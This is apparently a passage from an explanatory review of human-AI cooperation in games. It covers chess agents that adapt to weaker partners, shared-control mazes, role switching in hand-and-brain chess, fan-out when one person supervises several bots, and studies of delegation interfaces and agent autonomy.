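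Tricking alone could change the choice in the earlier example. Suppose a third move leaves a 60% chance of winning against a good reply, but the weak opponent would fall into a trap half the time, which would raise the chance to 90%. The opponents also flip a coin, so the expected chance is

½ × 60 + ½ × (½ × 60 + ½ × 90) = 67.5%

This is better than the quiet move's 64%, as long as the partner's next move is easy. The agent would choose the trap, although it does nothing to help its partner.

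Hamade and colleagues also built some versions of their agents designed only to trick opponents and others designed only to help their partners. The distinction matters in other games because an agent that had mainly learned to set traps would lose much of its advantage in a cooperative game against computer-controlled enemies that never make human mistakes. A player who wants to understand the game may also prefer a partner that keeps the position manageable to one that wins through traps the player doesn't notice.

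### Do people behave like the imitation partners?

No people played in Hamade and colleagues' experiments. All the weak partners and opponents were Maia engines. This made it possible to play many games under identical conditions, but it also gave the agents an advantage they wouldn't have with people. The expector used Maia to predict the moves of a partner that was also Maia. With a human partner, even Maia-3 would predict the wrong move more than 40% of the time.

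*Otter* (2026) reports that its engine, another that imitates people, predicts too few blunders, and describes this as a limitation of all earlier human chess models. Serious mistakes are rare, so a model that learns the most common moves gives them little weight. Human partners may therefore need more protection than Maia did, and their mistakes may be harder to predict. Unlike a person, an engine also can't get annoyed or learn when its partner avoids an obvious winning move.

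People can now play hand and brain with Maia. The site Maia Chess (2024) released a public mode for it, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied people who chose between the two roles as they played. Neither tests whether a skill-compatible agent leaves people in better positions than an ordinary engine does.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied an assistant that replaces a few of a player's moves. They compared choosing Stockfish's best move with a method they call Valuemax, which chooses the move with the highest expected result if a person of the player's rating makes all the moves that follow. To estimate those results, they retrained a version of Leela on 256 million positions from human games, with the players' ratings as an input.

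In simulations at random positions, playing a single Valuemax move instead of Stockfish's raised the win rate by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Stronger players make fewer mistakes, so there is less reason to steer them away from difficult positions.

In the simulations, the best kind of help also depended on how many moves the assistant replaced. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish when the assistant replaced up to half of the moves, which is about the strong agent's share in tag team. For players rated 2400, it did better only up to about 5%. Valuemax assumes that the person will make every later move, and this becomes less accurate as the assistant moves more often.

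Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, with ratings between 800 and 2400. Each played 30 games from positions in which one move had just been made for them. The move was Stockfish's in ten games, the Valuemax move in ten, and a typical human move in ten. The player then finished the game against an engine that imitated a person of similar strength, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

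Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the Valuemax move than after either of the others (*p* < 0.001). At the lowest level, its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. At the highest levels there was no difference between the two, although the model had predicted an advantage of at least 20 points at every level. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong club players could follow up Stockfish's moves.

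This is good evidence that the basic idea applies to people, at least when they take over after a single move. But the size of the effect isn't typical, because the researchers chose positions where they expected a large difference. In the random positions, the simulated advantage was at most a few points. The opponent also imitated a fallible person, so some of the gain may have come from tricking it. And the players started after the move was on the board, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted a worse-looking move from an assistant, or how they would feel about handing over half their game.

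### One token and two mazes

In chess, both partners see the whole board and differ only in how they judge the position. In other games, a move that looks strange to one player may make sense because of something only their partner can see. In the board game Gnomes at Night, for example, two players move one token through a maze, but each sees a different set of walls and can move the token only where their own side is open. One player may therefore be able to move the token where a wall blocks the other.

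Chen, Fried and Topcu used this game as a test in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (2024). They call it a "shared-control game", but in Sheridan and Verplank's terms the players trade control, since only one of them moves the token at a time. Originally each turn was a single move. In *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues let each player make several moves before passing control.

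The agent has to work out where the human can go. For every possible step in the human's maze, it keeps one score, α, for evidence that the way is open and another, β, for evidence of a wall. Both start at 1, and the agent's belief that the way is open is

*b* = α / (α + β)

so it starts at 0.5. When the human moves right from a square, the agent adds a fairly large amount to α for moving right, and a smaller amount to β for each of the other directions. The second amount is smaller because the human may simply not have wanted to go that way.

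With invented amounts of 2 and 0.5, the belief that the human can move right rises to 3/4 = 0.75, and the belief for each other direction falls to 1/2.5 = 0.4. The walls don't move, so a player who has gone right once can certainly do it again, but the rule oddly brings the belief close to 1 only after many repetitions.

Before passing control, the human can mark a series of squares they would like the agent to visit, so the agent doesn't have to guess the human's plan. The agent can do the same for the human. Chen and colleagues call such a series a *multi-step intent*. Their agent also deduces where walls are from the human's actions.

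The agent uses both kinds of information in a Monte Carlo tree search, where passing control is one of the possible actions. The search includes moves the human might make later, weighted by the agent's belief that they are possible. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step loses 1. The agent also gets a bonus for landing on a marked square, up to 1 point for the last one and less for those before it. If each earlier square is worth 0.9 times the next, three marked squares earn 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The three steps then lose 0.29 points in total, instead of the 3 they would lose without the bonus.

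The marks can therefore determine which of several similar routes the agent takes, but the agent never gains by wandering along them. It may also ignore them if it finds a much shorter route. This helps it reach the goal quickly, but several people in the later study were frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore their paths.

Chen and colleagues first tested pairs of agents in three mazes of 9 by 9 squares, running every combination of start and goal ten times. The search agent with multi-step intents needed fewer steps and fewer changes of control than search agents with no intents or with only the next square marked. All the search agents reached the goal in over 99% of games. A simpler agent, which followed the shortest path it believed to be open and passed control when it hit a wall, reached the goal in 88%. It did well in easy mazes but had trouble finding a detour when the same square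 blocked both players.

Eighteen university students then played with three of the agents, using the same three start and goal positions with each:

| Compared with | Success rate | Median steps | Median changes of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple shortest-path agent | 18.5 points higher | 1.5 fewer | 12 fewer |
| The agent given only the next square | 5.6 points higher | 11.5 fewer | 5 fewer |

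The figures are for the agent with multi-step intents. Participants also found this agent less frustrating, less mentally demanding and more satisfying. Many liked being able to see what it needed from them, even when it didn't clearly play better.

Each agent played only 54 games with people, so the difference of 5.6 percentage points amounts to three games. The 18.5-point difference amounts to ten games, which is more convincing, but that agent also lacked the search. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for the advantage of long plans over single steps. It also used only one maze, and the paper reports no significance tests for these results.

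Some participants used the marks in a way the designers hadn't planned. They marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were trapped in it, which saved them from moving the token along every wall. The agent couldn't interpret this message because it treated every marked square as a place to go.

### When the agent decides whose turn it is

In tag team, a coin flip determines who moves, while in Gnomes at Night, whoever has control decides when to pass it on. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model decide who takes control on each turn. The model and a human each have a character in a maze, and the team wins when either character reaches the target. Only one character can move per turn. The model can move its own character, tell the human which way to go, or let the human decide. The human can ignore its advice.

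The researchers varied which character was closer. The shortest route was always five steps, and the other character's was five or seven. A model with the longer route should let the human move, because taking its own route would waste two turns. When the routes are equal, it gains nothing by involving the human.

Li and colleagues first tested whether each model could solve such mazes alone. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ solved all 50, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 49, and Command R solved 11. In the team game, the three capable models almost always moved their own character first when the human had no advantage. When the human was closer, they gave the human the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. Command R involved the human in roughly 60% to 65% of its decisions wherever the characters stood.

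How often an agent hands over control is a poor measure of how well it cooperates. Command R asked for help often, whether or not the human was well placed to give it. The capable models asked more selectively, though they still started with the wrong character in about a fifth of the games where the human was closer. The evidence is limited to small mazes and four human players, all of whom were among the paper's authors and knew what the experiment was about.

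The models always started a game by telling the human where to go, never by letting the human choose the direction. That was reasonable in this maze because the model had the whole map and the human saw only the surrounding area. A player who can see a passage that the agent can't, as in Gnomes at Night, would have a better reason to want to choose the direction as well as make the move.

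## Hand-and-brain chess: players who choose their share of control each turn

In hand-and-brain chess, the brain names a type of piece and the hand moves one. These roles ordinarily stay fixed for the whole game. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues instead let the player choose a role before every move, and an engine of fixed strength took the other. The engine couldn't ask for a role or refuse one.

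The first results came from eight club players. A larger version of the experiment had 21 players, who made 1,167 moves in 21 games, so its results are better evidence where the two disagree. The researchers recorded the players' eye movements and faces during play and interviewed them afterwards.

### One turn under each choice

Suppose the player wants to save a knight that her opponent has just attacked. If she chooses to be the brain, she says "knight", and the engine decides which knight to move and where. It may bring the threatened knight to safety, put it on a worse square, or move the other knight.

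If the player chooses to be the hand, the engine names a piece first. If it names the knight, she can pick the square herself, but if it names the bishop, she has to move a bishop and may lose the knight.

The brain and the hand share control of each move, and how much each has depends on the position. If a player in check has only three legal moves, each with a different type of piece, the brain decides the move by naming the piece. If only the king can move, the brain has nothing to decide and the hand has full control. One of the 21 players chose to be the brain in positions with few legal moves, such as when in check. Many players felt that the brain had more control in general.

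Before the game, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar or lower rating, and 14 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger partner. In play, they split their turns about equally between the roles, with 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain. They changed roles on 405 turns (35%), or about 19 times per game.

A player who picked a role by coin flip would change on half of the turns. People also tend to repeat the same task in laboratory experiments where they choose between two simple ones, such as classifying a letter or naming the colour around it. *The Role of Effector-Specific Task Representations in Voluntary Task Switching* calls this the most typical finding of such experiments. In *Does temporal predictability of tasks influence task choice?*, participants switched on 29.7% of free choices. *Scaling of the Parameters for Cost Balancing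 in Self-Organized Task Switching* says people may be avoiding the effort of switching, and reports that they switch more often when switching earns a reward. Chess players also have tactical reasons to keep a role, so their 35% switch rate doesn't show how much effort mattered.

### What came before a switch

Players looked around the board more widely before they switched. Their *gaze entropy*, which is higher when gaze is spread over more places and less predictable, averaged 5.04 before a switch and 4.78 otherwise. Their gaze also ranged further up and down the board, with an average vertical spread of 633 pixels before a switch and 563 otherwise. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but they were small next to the variation from turn to turn, which had standard deviations of about 1.6 for entropy and 310 pixels for vertical spread. A player's gaze on a single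 turn is therefore a weak predictor of whether they are about to switch.

Longer thinking may explain some of the difference, since a player who takes more time can look at more squares. The data for the switch predictor imply that players took about 6.8 seconds to choose a role when they switched and 5.7 seconds when they didn't.

The eight-player version found that positions were also more *fragile* before a switch. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, introduced this measure to find the turning points of a game. He draws a network with an arrow from each piece to every piece it attacks or defends. The fragility of the position is

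*F* = Σ *g*(*p*) *a*(*p*)

where *a*(*p*) is 1 if piece *p* is under attack and 0 otherwise. The value *g*(*p*) is high when many of the shortest routes between other pieces run through *p*, because capturing it could then start a series of exchanges.

Suppose a black bishop attacks a white knight, which defends a pawn and attacks a black rook, and the only other pieces are the two kings. The five pieces besides the knight form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The routes for two of these pairs, from the bishop to the pawn and from the bishop to the rook, run through the knight, so the knight's *g* is 2/20 = 0.1. The rook is also under attack, but no route runs through it, so its *g* is 0 and the fragility is 0.1.

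With 21 players, the difference in fragility before a switch could be due to chance (*p* = 0.126). Fragility after the move was about 31% higher on switching turns (*p* = 0.021), but this can't have influenced the player's choice of role. The earlier finding therefore looks doubtful. Fragility also measures tension between the pieces, and a tense position can be easy for a player who knows what to do.

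Surprise didn't predict switching in either version. Software estimated it from the player's face between the opponent's move and the choice of role, and the averages for the larger group were nearly the same whether or not the player switched (*p* = 0.88). This is only weak evidence that surprise doesn't matter, because people can be surprised without showing it, and the measurement began after the opponent's reply, too late to catch the player's first reaction to their partner's move. In interviews, players said that their partner's unexpected moves did change their choices.

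### Worse moves on switching turns

The researchers judged the moves with the engine Stockfish, which evaluates positions in *centipawns*, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. The loss on a turn is how far the evaluation fell after the move, with any improvement counted as zero. In the first version, the average loss was 42.8 centipawns on switching turns and 33.2 on other turns. In the larger version, the averages were 78.9 and 59.9. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between players, the loss was 29% higher on switching turns (*p* = 0.005).

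It would be easy to conclude that switching makes people play worse. But players may switch more often in hard positions, where they would lose more anyway. In the following invented example, every turn in an easy position loses 40 centipawns and every turn in a hard one loses 120, whether or not the player switches:

| | Easy positions | Hard positions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player switches | 20 turns | 15 turns | 74 |
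| Player keeps the role | 50 turns | 15 turns | 58 |

Switching has no effect here, yet the gap is 16 centipawns, nearly as large as the real gap of 19. The gap appears because hard positions make up 43% of the switching turns but 23% of the others. The fragility results don't rule out the same explanation for the real gap, because they don't measure how hard a position was for the person playing it.

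The loss also depends on both partners. When the player is the brain, the engine chooses the move, and when she is the hand, the engine may have named the wrong piece. A player who switches to the brain after losing trust in her partner could name the right piece and still suffer a large loss if the engine moves it badly.

Switching roles might still do some harm. In the laboratory experiments with letters and colours, people respond more slowly and make more errors when they switch tasks. To test this in chess, a researcher could use a coin flip on some turns to determine whether the player keeps her role or changes it. Hard positions would then be about equally common on turns with and without a change, and any remaining difference would be due to the change of role.

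### Managing effort, risk and a doubtful partner

In the interviews, players said they chose the hand to reduce effort and the brain to reduce risk. One liked being the hand when there were too many options, because the engine narrowed them down to one type of piece. Another was the hand throughout the opening for the same reason. A player who had lost a knight because of one of the engine's early moves preferred to be the brain, to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in".

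Players revised their opinion of their engine partner as they watched its moves, and a few bad ones could change how they used the roles for the rest of the game. Some tested the engine deliberately. One player chose to be the hand when a piece was under threat, to see whether the engine would name that piece. This test carries little risk if the right move is obvious and the player can recover from a wrong answer.

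The engine could say only the type of piece, such as "knight" or "bishop", so players had to guess its reasons. Some assumed a strange choice was part of a plan they hadn't seen. One became convinced the engine was making worse moves on purpose as the game went on, though its strength was fixed, and another suspected it could play well but sometimes chose not to. This is collaboration confusion about why a partner acted. Players in the Rocket League study often misjudged which partner had acted, but the chess players always knew who had named the piece and who had moved it.

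After the game, players rated the partnership on four scales from 0 to 6:

| | All players | Players who won | Players who lost or drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the partner's moves | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Trust | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Cohesion as a team | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The researchers read the trust score as a lack of trust, though 3 is the middle of the scale. The fourth scale, satisfaction, averaged 2.7 and was about one point higher among winners. Winners and the other players differed statistically significantly only in cohesion (*p* = 0.025). Winning may have made players more generous about their partner, or pairs that worked well together may have won more often. With 13 winners and eight others, the study can't separate these explanations. A designer comparing two partners should still record who won, because the result may affect the ratings.

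### The mental cost of choosing

Players in the first version found it tiring to choose a role every turn. One player in the larger version described being the brain as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also predicting what the engine would do with it. When time ran short, this player went back to being the hand. Another player chose to be the brain under time pressure, because the engine moved quickly even when it moved badly. A game that automatically gave every hurried player the same role would therefore suit some and annoy others.

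*Patterns of Effective Human-Agent Teams* (Momose, Weekes and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which players worked with an agent on a manoeuvring game, based on a program called Moonlander, while doing a memory task. Their result combined both tasks, so they had to judge when helping the agent was worth taking attention away from the memory task. For example, they should not step in if doing so would gain three points in the game but lose five in the memory task.

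Momose and colleagues expected the best teams to share control in a different pattern from the worst, and expected displays that gave players a better view of the situation to make the pattern clearer. They saw different patterns but described their preliminary results as inconclusive. The experiment's method is more useful than its findings. Chess players who spend effort on choosing a role have less left for choosing a move, but the chess study did not measure that effort separately. A simple second task that tests memory could do so. If players remembered less when they had to choose a role every turn than when they kept one role all game, the difference would show how much effort the choice took.

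A designer could also reduce the number of choices. The player might keep her current role until she presses a button, so that keeping it takes no thought, or she might set a rule such as "I'm the brain whenever we're in check". Players kept their role on about two-thirds of turns, which suggests that fewer choices would suit them.

### Predicting a switch

If software could predict when a player was about to switch roles, it could offer the other role only at that moment. Nargund and colleagues trained a program to predict switches from the player's gaze and thinking time, the state of the game and the roles chosen on earlier turns.

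In the first version, the program's predictions were 64.7% accurate. Always guessing "no switch" would have been right about as often, because players kept their role on about 65% of turns. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored the program on samples taken every second, so long turns counted more than short ones. In the larger version, switches made up 35% of turns but 39% of samples, so always guessing "no switch" would have been right on only 61% of samples.

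Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful such a program is. If players switch on 35 of 100 turns, a program that always guesses "no switch" is right 65 times but never finds a switch. A program that finds 20 of the switches and raises 20 false alarms is also right 65 times, because it correctly predicts no switch on 45 turns. The second program could be useful if a false alarm only lights up a small icon, and useless if it interrupts the game.

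For the larger version, the researchers used a better measure, which combines *precision*, the proportion of predicted switches that really happen, and *recall*, the proportion of real switches that the program finds. Making the program predict switches less readily tends to raise precision but lower recall, so the measure combines the two across all such settings into one score, where 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.56, compared with 0.39 for random guessing, and gaze and the state of the game contributed most. It would still raise many false alarms, and it would need an eye tracker, which few players own.

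Even a perfect predictor of this kind would predict only what players are about to do. Turns when players switched went worse on average than other turns, so software that learned to encourage switches whenever players tend to make them might repeat their mistakes. The researchers suggest using predictions to offer help or a different division of the work, while leaving the decision to the player. An agent that decided when to hand over control, as in Electric Elves, would need to estimate which role was better for the team.

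### When a pair beats the better partner

The players won 13 of their 21 games, drew four and lost four. This doesn't show whether the partnership helped, because the experiment didn't compare the pairs with the player alone and the engine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Few if any of the tasks were like a game played for fun. In most, an AI advised people on a decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake.

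Each result is a *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Pair compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
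| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

Pairs usually did better than the person alone, but on average they did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs beat both partners mainly when the person was the stronger one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

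One set of experiments in the collection illustrates this. It used the same set-up for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people and the AI together reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the pair reached 90%, which was better than either alone.

The same may apply to a player who chooses her role every turn. A strong player can tell when the engine has made a poor choice and take the role that limits the damage, while a beginner with a strong engine may take control at the wrong moments. The chess study can't test this because each player had only one game and the researchers didn't compare pairs by which partner was stronger.

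In hand-and-brain chess, each partner made one part of a decision, whereas in most of these experiments the AI and the person each made a complete decision and the person picked between them. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average *g* against the better partner was +0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

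An update by the same researchers gives this idea some more support. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) and worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks (*p* = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). The researchers treat this finding as tentative and in need of further testing, because experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways, and because the analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

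Dividing the work should help most when each partner is better at a different part. There is little reason to expect this in hand-and-brain chess, because an engine that is good at choosing moves is usually also good at choosing which piece to move. In Rocket League, by contrast, a player who can steer but can't reach the jump button gains a great deal from a copilot that jumps. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that one of the partners can't do alone, so its average doesn't cover cases like the seven Rocket League players who couldn't have played without help.

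## Capture the flag: one person supervising a team of bots

In hand-and-brain chess, the player sees every move her partner makes, but a player who commands eight bots in capture the flag can't follow them all. While she sends one bot around the left side of the field, another may be stuck behind a rock, and a third may be standing idle near an unguarded flag. Her attention is now the scarce resource, and she has to divide it among the bots.

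Much of the research on this problem used simulated robots, because armies wanted one soldier to manage several real ones. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), a workshop summary, warns that managing more than one robot strains operators and that overload can lead to errors. Operators can also focus on one task for too long, or let something new but unimportant distract them. Players of strategy games focus too long on one task when they try to perfect a small battle while the enemy destroys their base.

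### How many bots one player can keep busy

*Fan-out* is the number of agents that one person can usefully run at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a simple formula for it:

*FO* = *AT* / *IT*

The activity time, *AT*, is how long an agent works usefully after each order. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person spends on an agent to give each order. Suppose a bot works usefully for 20 seconds after an order, and each order takes the player 5 seconds. She can give four orders in 20 seconds, so she can keep about four bots busy.

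A car has a fan-out of about 1, because the driver has to steer almost all the time it is moving. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many. Most game bots are somewhere in between.

Olsen and Wood expect the interaction time to grow with the size of the team, although the formula appears to treat it as fixed. They divide this time into four parts: checking all the agents and choosing one, remembering what that agent was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the order. The first two take longer when there are more agents.

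Suppose that an order keeps a bot busy for 20 seconds, and that deciding and giving it takes the player 3 seconds, plus half a second per bot on the team for checking and remembering. With four bots, each order takes 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 seconds, so she can keep all four busy. With eight bots, each order takes 7 seconds, and she can keep only 20/7, or about three, busy, because she spends time checking bots that she then has no time to command.

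Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for hidden targets. They had first paid students to take part individually, but some made little effort, so they switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people raced at a time, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The average number of moving robots served as the measure of fan-out:

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, on a display too small for the maze |
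|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The robots' capability affected fan-out the most, but the maze and the display mattered too. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because they ran into trouble sooner. So a player can probably run fewer bots in a fast shooter than in a slow strategy game, even if the bots are equally capable.

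These results support the formula only indirectly. Players spend most of the interaction time thinking, which can't be timed directly, so the researchers calculated it by dividing the activity time by the fan-out. They reasoned that if the formula was right, the result should be the same for all three types of robot, since players commanded them in the same way. The values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, which didn't differ significantly, though with eight people a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. On the small display, however, the simplest robots needed more interaction time than the others. Players could barely keep one of them moving, and spent their time giving orders instead of planning.

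An operator can also be overloaded at times even when the average workload is manageable. At the National Research Council workshop, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported that experimental ground vehicles drove themselves about 88% of the time, and that each human intervention took one to three minutes. If every vehicle needs an operator 12% of the time, one operator can serve at most 1/0.12, or about eight vehicles. But if eight vehicles needed help independently, two or more would need it at the same moment about a quarter of the time. These overlaps would be more frequent in a game, because an ambush hits several bots at once.

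### Calling a play

A player can raise fan-out by giving the same order to several bots. If an order takes 5 seconds to give and four bots carry it out, the player spends 1.25 seconds per bot. Similarly, a sports coach can call a named play because the players know their parts well enough to work out the details.

*Playbook* is a family of interfaces based on this idea. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, proposed it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, such as surveillance aircraft that watch a large area. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, explains how an operator uses a prototype to plan a mission for several aircraft:

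1. The operator picks a type of mission, such as an attack on an airfield. The software already has a template for it, which consists of flying in, attacking and flying out.
2. The operator fills in four details that the software can't supply: the target, the home base, and two places where the aircraft gather.
3. The operator can add as much detail as they like, for example by choosing the aircraft, having them fly in formation or setting an altitude.
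4. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the software fills in whatever is still open. If the plan is impossible, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel supply, it reports the problem.

The operator can make a complete plan in as few as five selections because they and the software share a *task model*, a tree that divides each task into smaller ones and lists different ways of doing them. The operator can give an order at any level of the tree, and the software can fill in everything below it. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that delegation always requires a shared model of this kind.

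Miller distinguishes five things that a supervisor can specify. In capture the flag, they might be:

| What the player gives | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | "Get their flag" |
| A plan | "Draw the defenders to the left, then raid from the right" |
| Something to avoid | "Stay off the bridge" |
| Something to include | "Bot 5 goes through the tunnel" |
| Priorities | "Keeping our flag matters more than taking theirs" |

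Priorities are useful when the player can't foresee what will happen, because the bots can compare their options by how well each one serves the priorities. The mission-planning prototype handled only plans and things to include, while a separate system for sharing out battlefield communications used priorities.

The player also has to decide how much the bots may do without her agreement. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) lists seven levels of authority, from none to full. At the five levels in between, the software may only comment on the person's plan, recommend its own plan, act once the person approves, act until the person overrides it, or act freely and report afterwards. The level can differ between parts of one task. A player might let her defenders act until she overrides them, but insist on approving any raid that leaves the flag unguarded.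 Miller points out that a person who can override the software may still not step in soon enough. A player with eight bots may not be watching when she needs to intervene.

### RoboFlag: plays, waypoints or both

RoboFlag is a computer game in which two teams of simulated robots play capture the flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) used it to test a simple version of Playbook. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants could direct robots manually by setting *waypoints* (places for a robot to drive to) or use automatic plays, such as patrolling the border or circling to defend the flag.

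In the first experiment, the opposing team was unpredictably aggressive or defensive. Participants with the Playbook interface captured the flag more often and finished sooner. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they also reported a slightly higher workload. A play saves attention but may not suit the situation, and a player who can still control individual robots can correct it. For example, if a patrol leaves a gap, the player can close it by moving one robot a short distance.

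The third experiment separated two kinds of flexibility: which orders the player could give, and how many robots each order could cover. Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005), describes the eight interfaces. They included "superplays", which assign several robots to attack, to defend, or to do a mixture of both:

| Orders available | One robot at a time | All robots together | As many robots as the player chooses |
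|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays | Tested | – | Tested |
| Superplays | – | Tested | Tested |
| Any of the three | – | – | Tested |

The four flexible interfaces, listed in the last column, improved participants' performance when they had four robots but not when they had eight. Participants reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and when they had only waypoints than when they could use plays.

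Fan-out may explain this. Suppose again that a robot works for 20 seconds after each order. An order takes 4 seconds with a restricted interface and 5 seconds with a flexible one, because the player also has to choose the kind of order and the robots. Giving orders to four robots takes her 16 seconds with the restricted interface and 20 with the flexible one, so she can keep all four busy with either and give better orders with the flexible one. With eight robots, she can keep five busy with the restricted interface but only four with the flexible one, so the flexible interface helps only if its better orders make up for having one fewer robot at work.

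Furukawa tested a similar explanation by simulating one minute of a player's mental work 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The results resembled the participants' workload ratings, with high workload for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. But Furukawa built the simulation on the assumptions that players need longer to choose when they have more options and have to step in more often with eight robots. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is consistent with the ratings, but it isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

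The player in RoboFlag decided when to use automation, but software can also make that decision. In *Adaptive Automation*, Parasuraman et al. report an experiment in which participants supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software began identifying targets for participants if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes. Participants in this condition later noticed more changes than those who got the same help regardless of their performance. Workload was lower with either kind of help than with none.

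A game could similarly offer to take over a bot when the player keeps missing events on the map. Parasuraman et al. suggest that such systems should at first only ask for permission, or announce what they will do unless the person objects. They also warn that the more reliable an automatic adviser is, the less people check it, so they are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. After nine of the adviser's plays have worked, a player may call the tenth without looking at the field.

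### Blocks World for Teams: fewer orders and less insight

RoboFlag measured how well a player could run a team. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a smaller experiment on how a player's understanding changes as a single partner becomes more independent. The experiment used a game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and an agent each control one character, fetching coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivering them in a given order. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in their current room.

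The player collected blocks herself and also gave orders to the agent, which had more autonomy in each successive version:

| Version | Typical order | What the agent decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Enter the room", "Pick up the block" | Nothing |
| 2 | "Go to that room and enter it" | How to combine simple steps |
| 3 | "Find a red block" | Also which rooms to search |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal" | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

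The researchers wanted to rule out two common explanations for poor teamwork. The agent never made mistakes, so players couldn't suffer from trusting it too much. It also remembered everything it had seen and searched sensibly, using the method most people used in the game. However, it told the player only that it had finished a task, not where it was, what it had found in other rooms, or which block it was carrying.

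Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played all four versions. As the agent became more autonomous, they gave fewer orders and found it less demanding to work with. They also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were far stronger than chance would explain.

In version 1, the player knew where the agent was because she had sent it there. With each order she no longer had to give, she lost information about the agent, and the game didn't replace it. The researchers call this lack of insight *opacity*.

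Opacity mattered most in version 4, where the agent chose its own blocks. Suppose the team needs a red block and then a blue one. The player carries a red block to the drop zone, unaware that the agent is already carrying another. One of them has wasted a trip, although both made a reasonable choice. Version 4 was almost the only version in which the player and agent held blocks of the same colour at the same time. The agent also blocked the player's way into a room far more often than in the other versions.

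These problems affected the results less than one might expect. The average time to finish was shortest in the middle of the range and rose in version 4, but the differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the players were fastest in a version other than 4, but with four versions, chance alone would give 75%, a difference of only two of the 24 players. Teams lost ten blocks altogether, five of them in version 4, which is also too few to show much.

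A random layout could change the finishing time by over two minutes, while a duplicated trip added perhaps half a minute, so a real effect may have been too small to detect. The agent also stood idle much less in version 4 without any clear gain in speed, so choosing a version by how busy the bot was would have been misleading.

The players' opinions were clearer. Fifteen of the 24 thought version 3 performed best, and only four chose version 4. They also preferred to play with version 3 again, and this preference was statistically significant. They described it as predictable, and one liked that it was "automatic, but still have control". Some called it the cleverest, although the agent in version 4 could do more. In version 3, the player made the overall plan and the agent did the searching, which may be the more enjoyable way to divide the game.

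### Designing for partners who depend on each other

Johnson and colleagues conclude that more autonomy doesn't always improve a team's performance. The speed measurements don't establish that, but the duplicated trips and blocked doors support the narrower claim that an agent can work well alone but get in its partner's way if neither knows what the other is doing.

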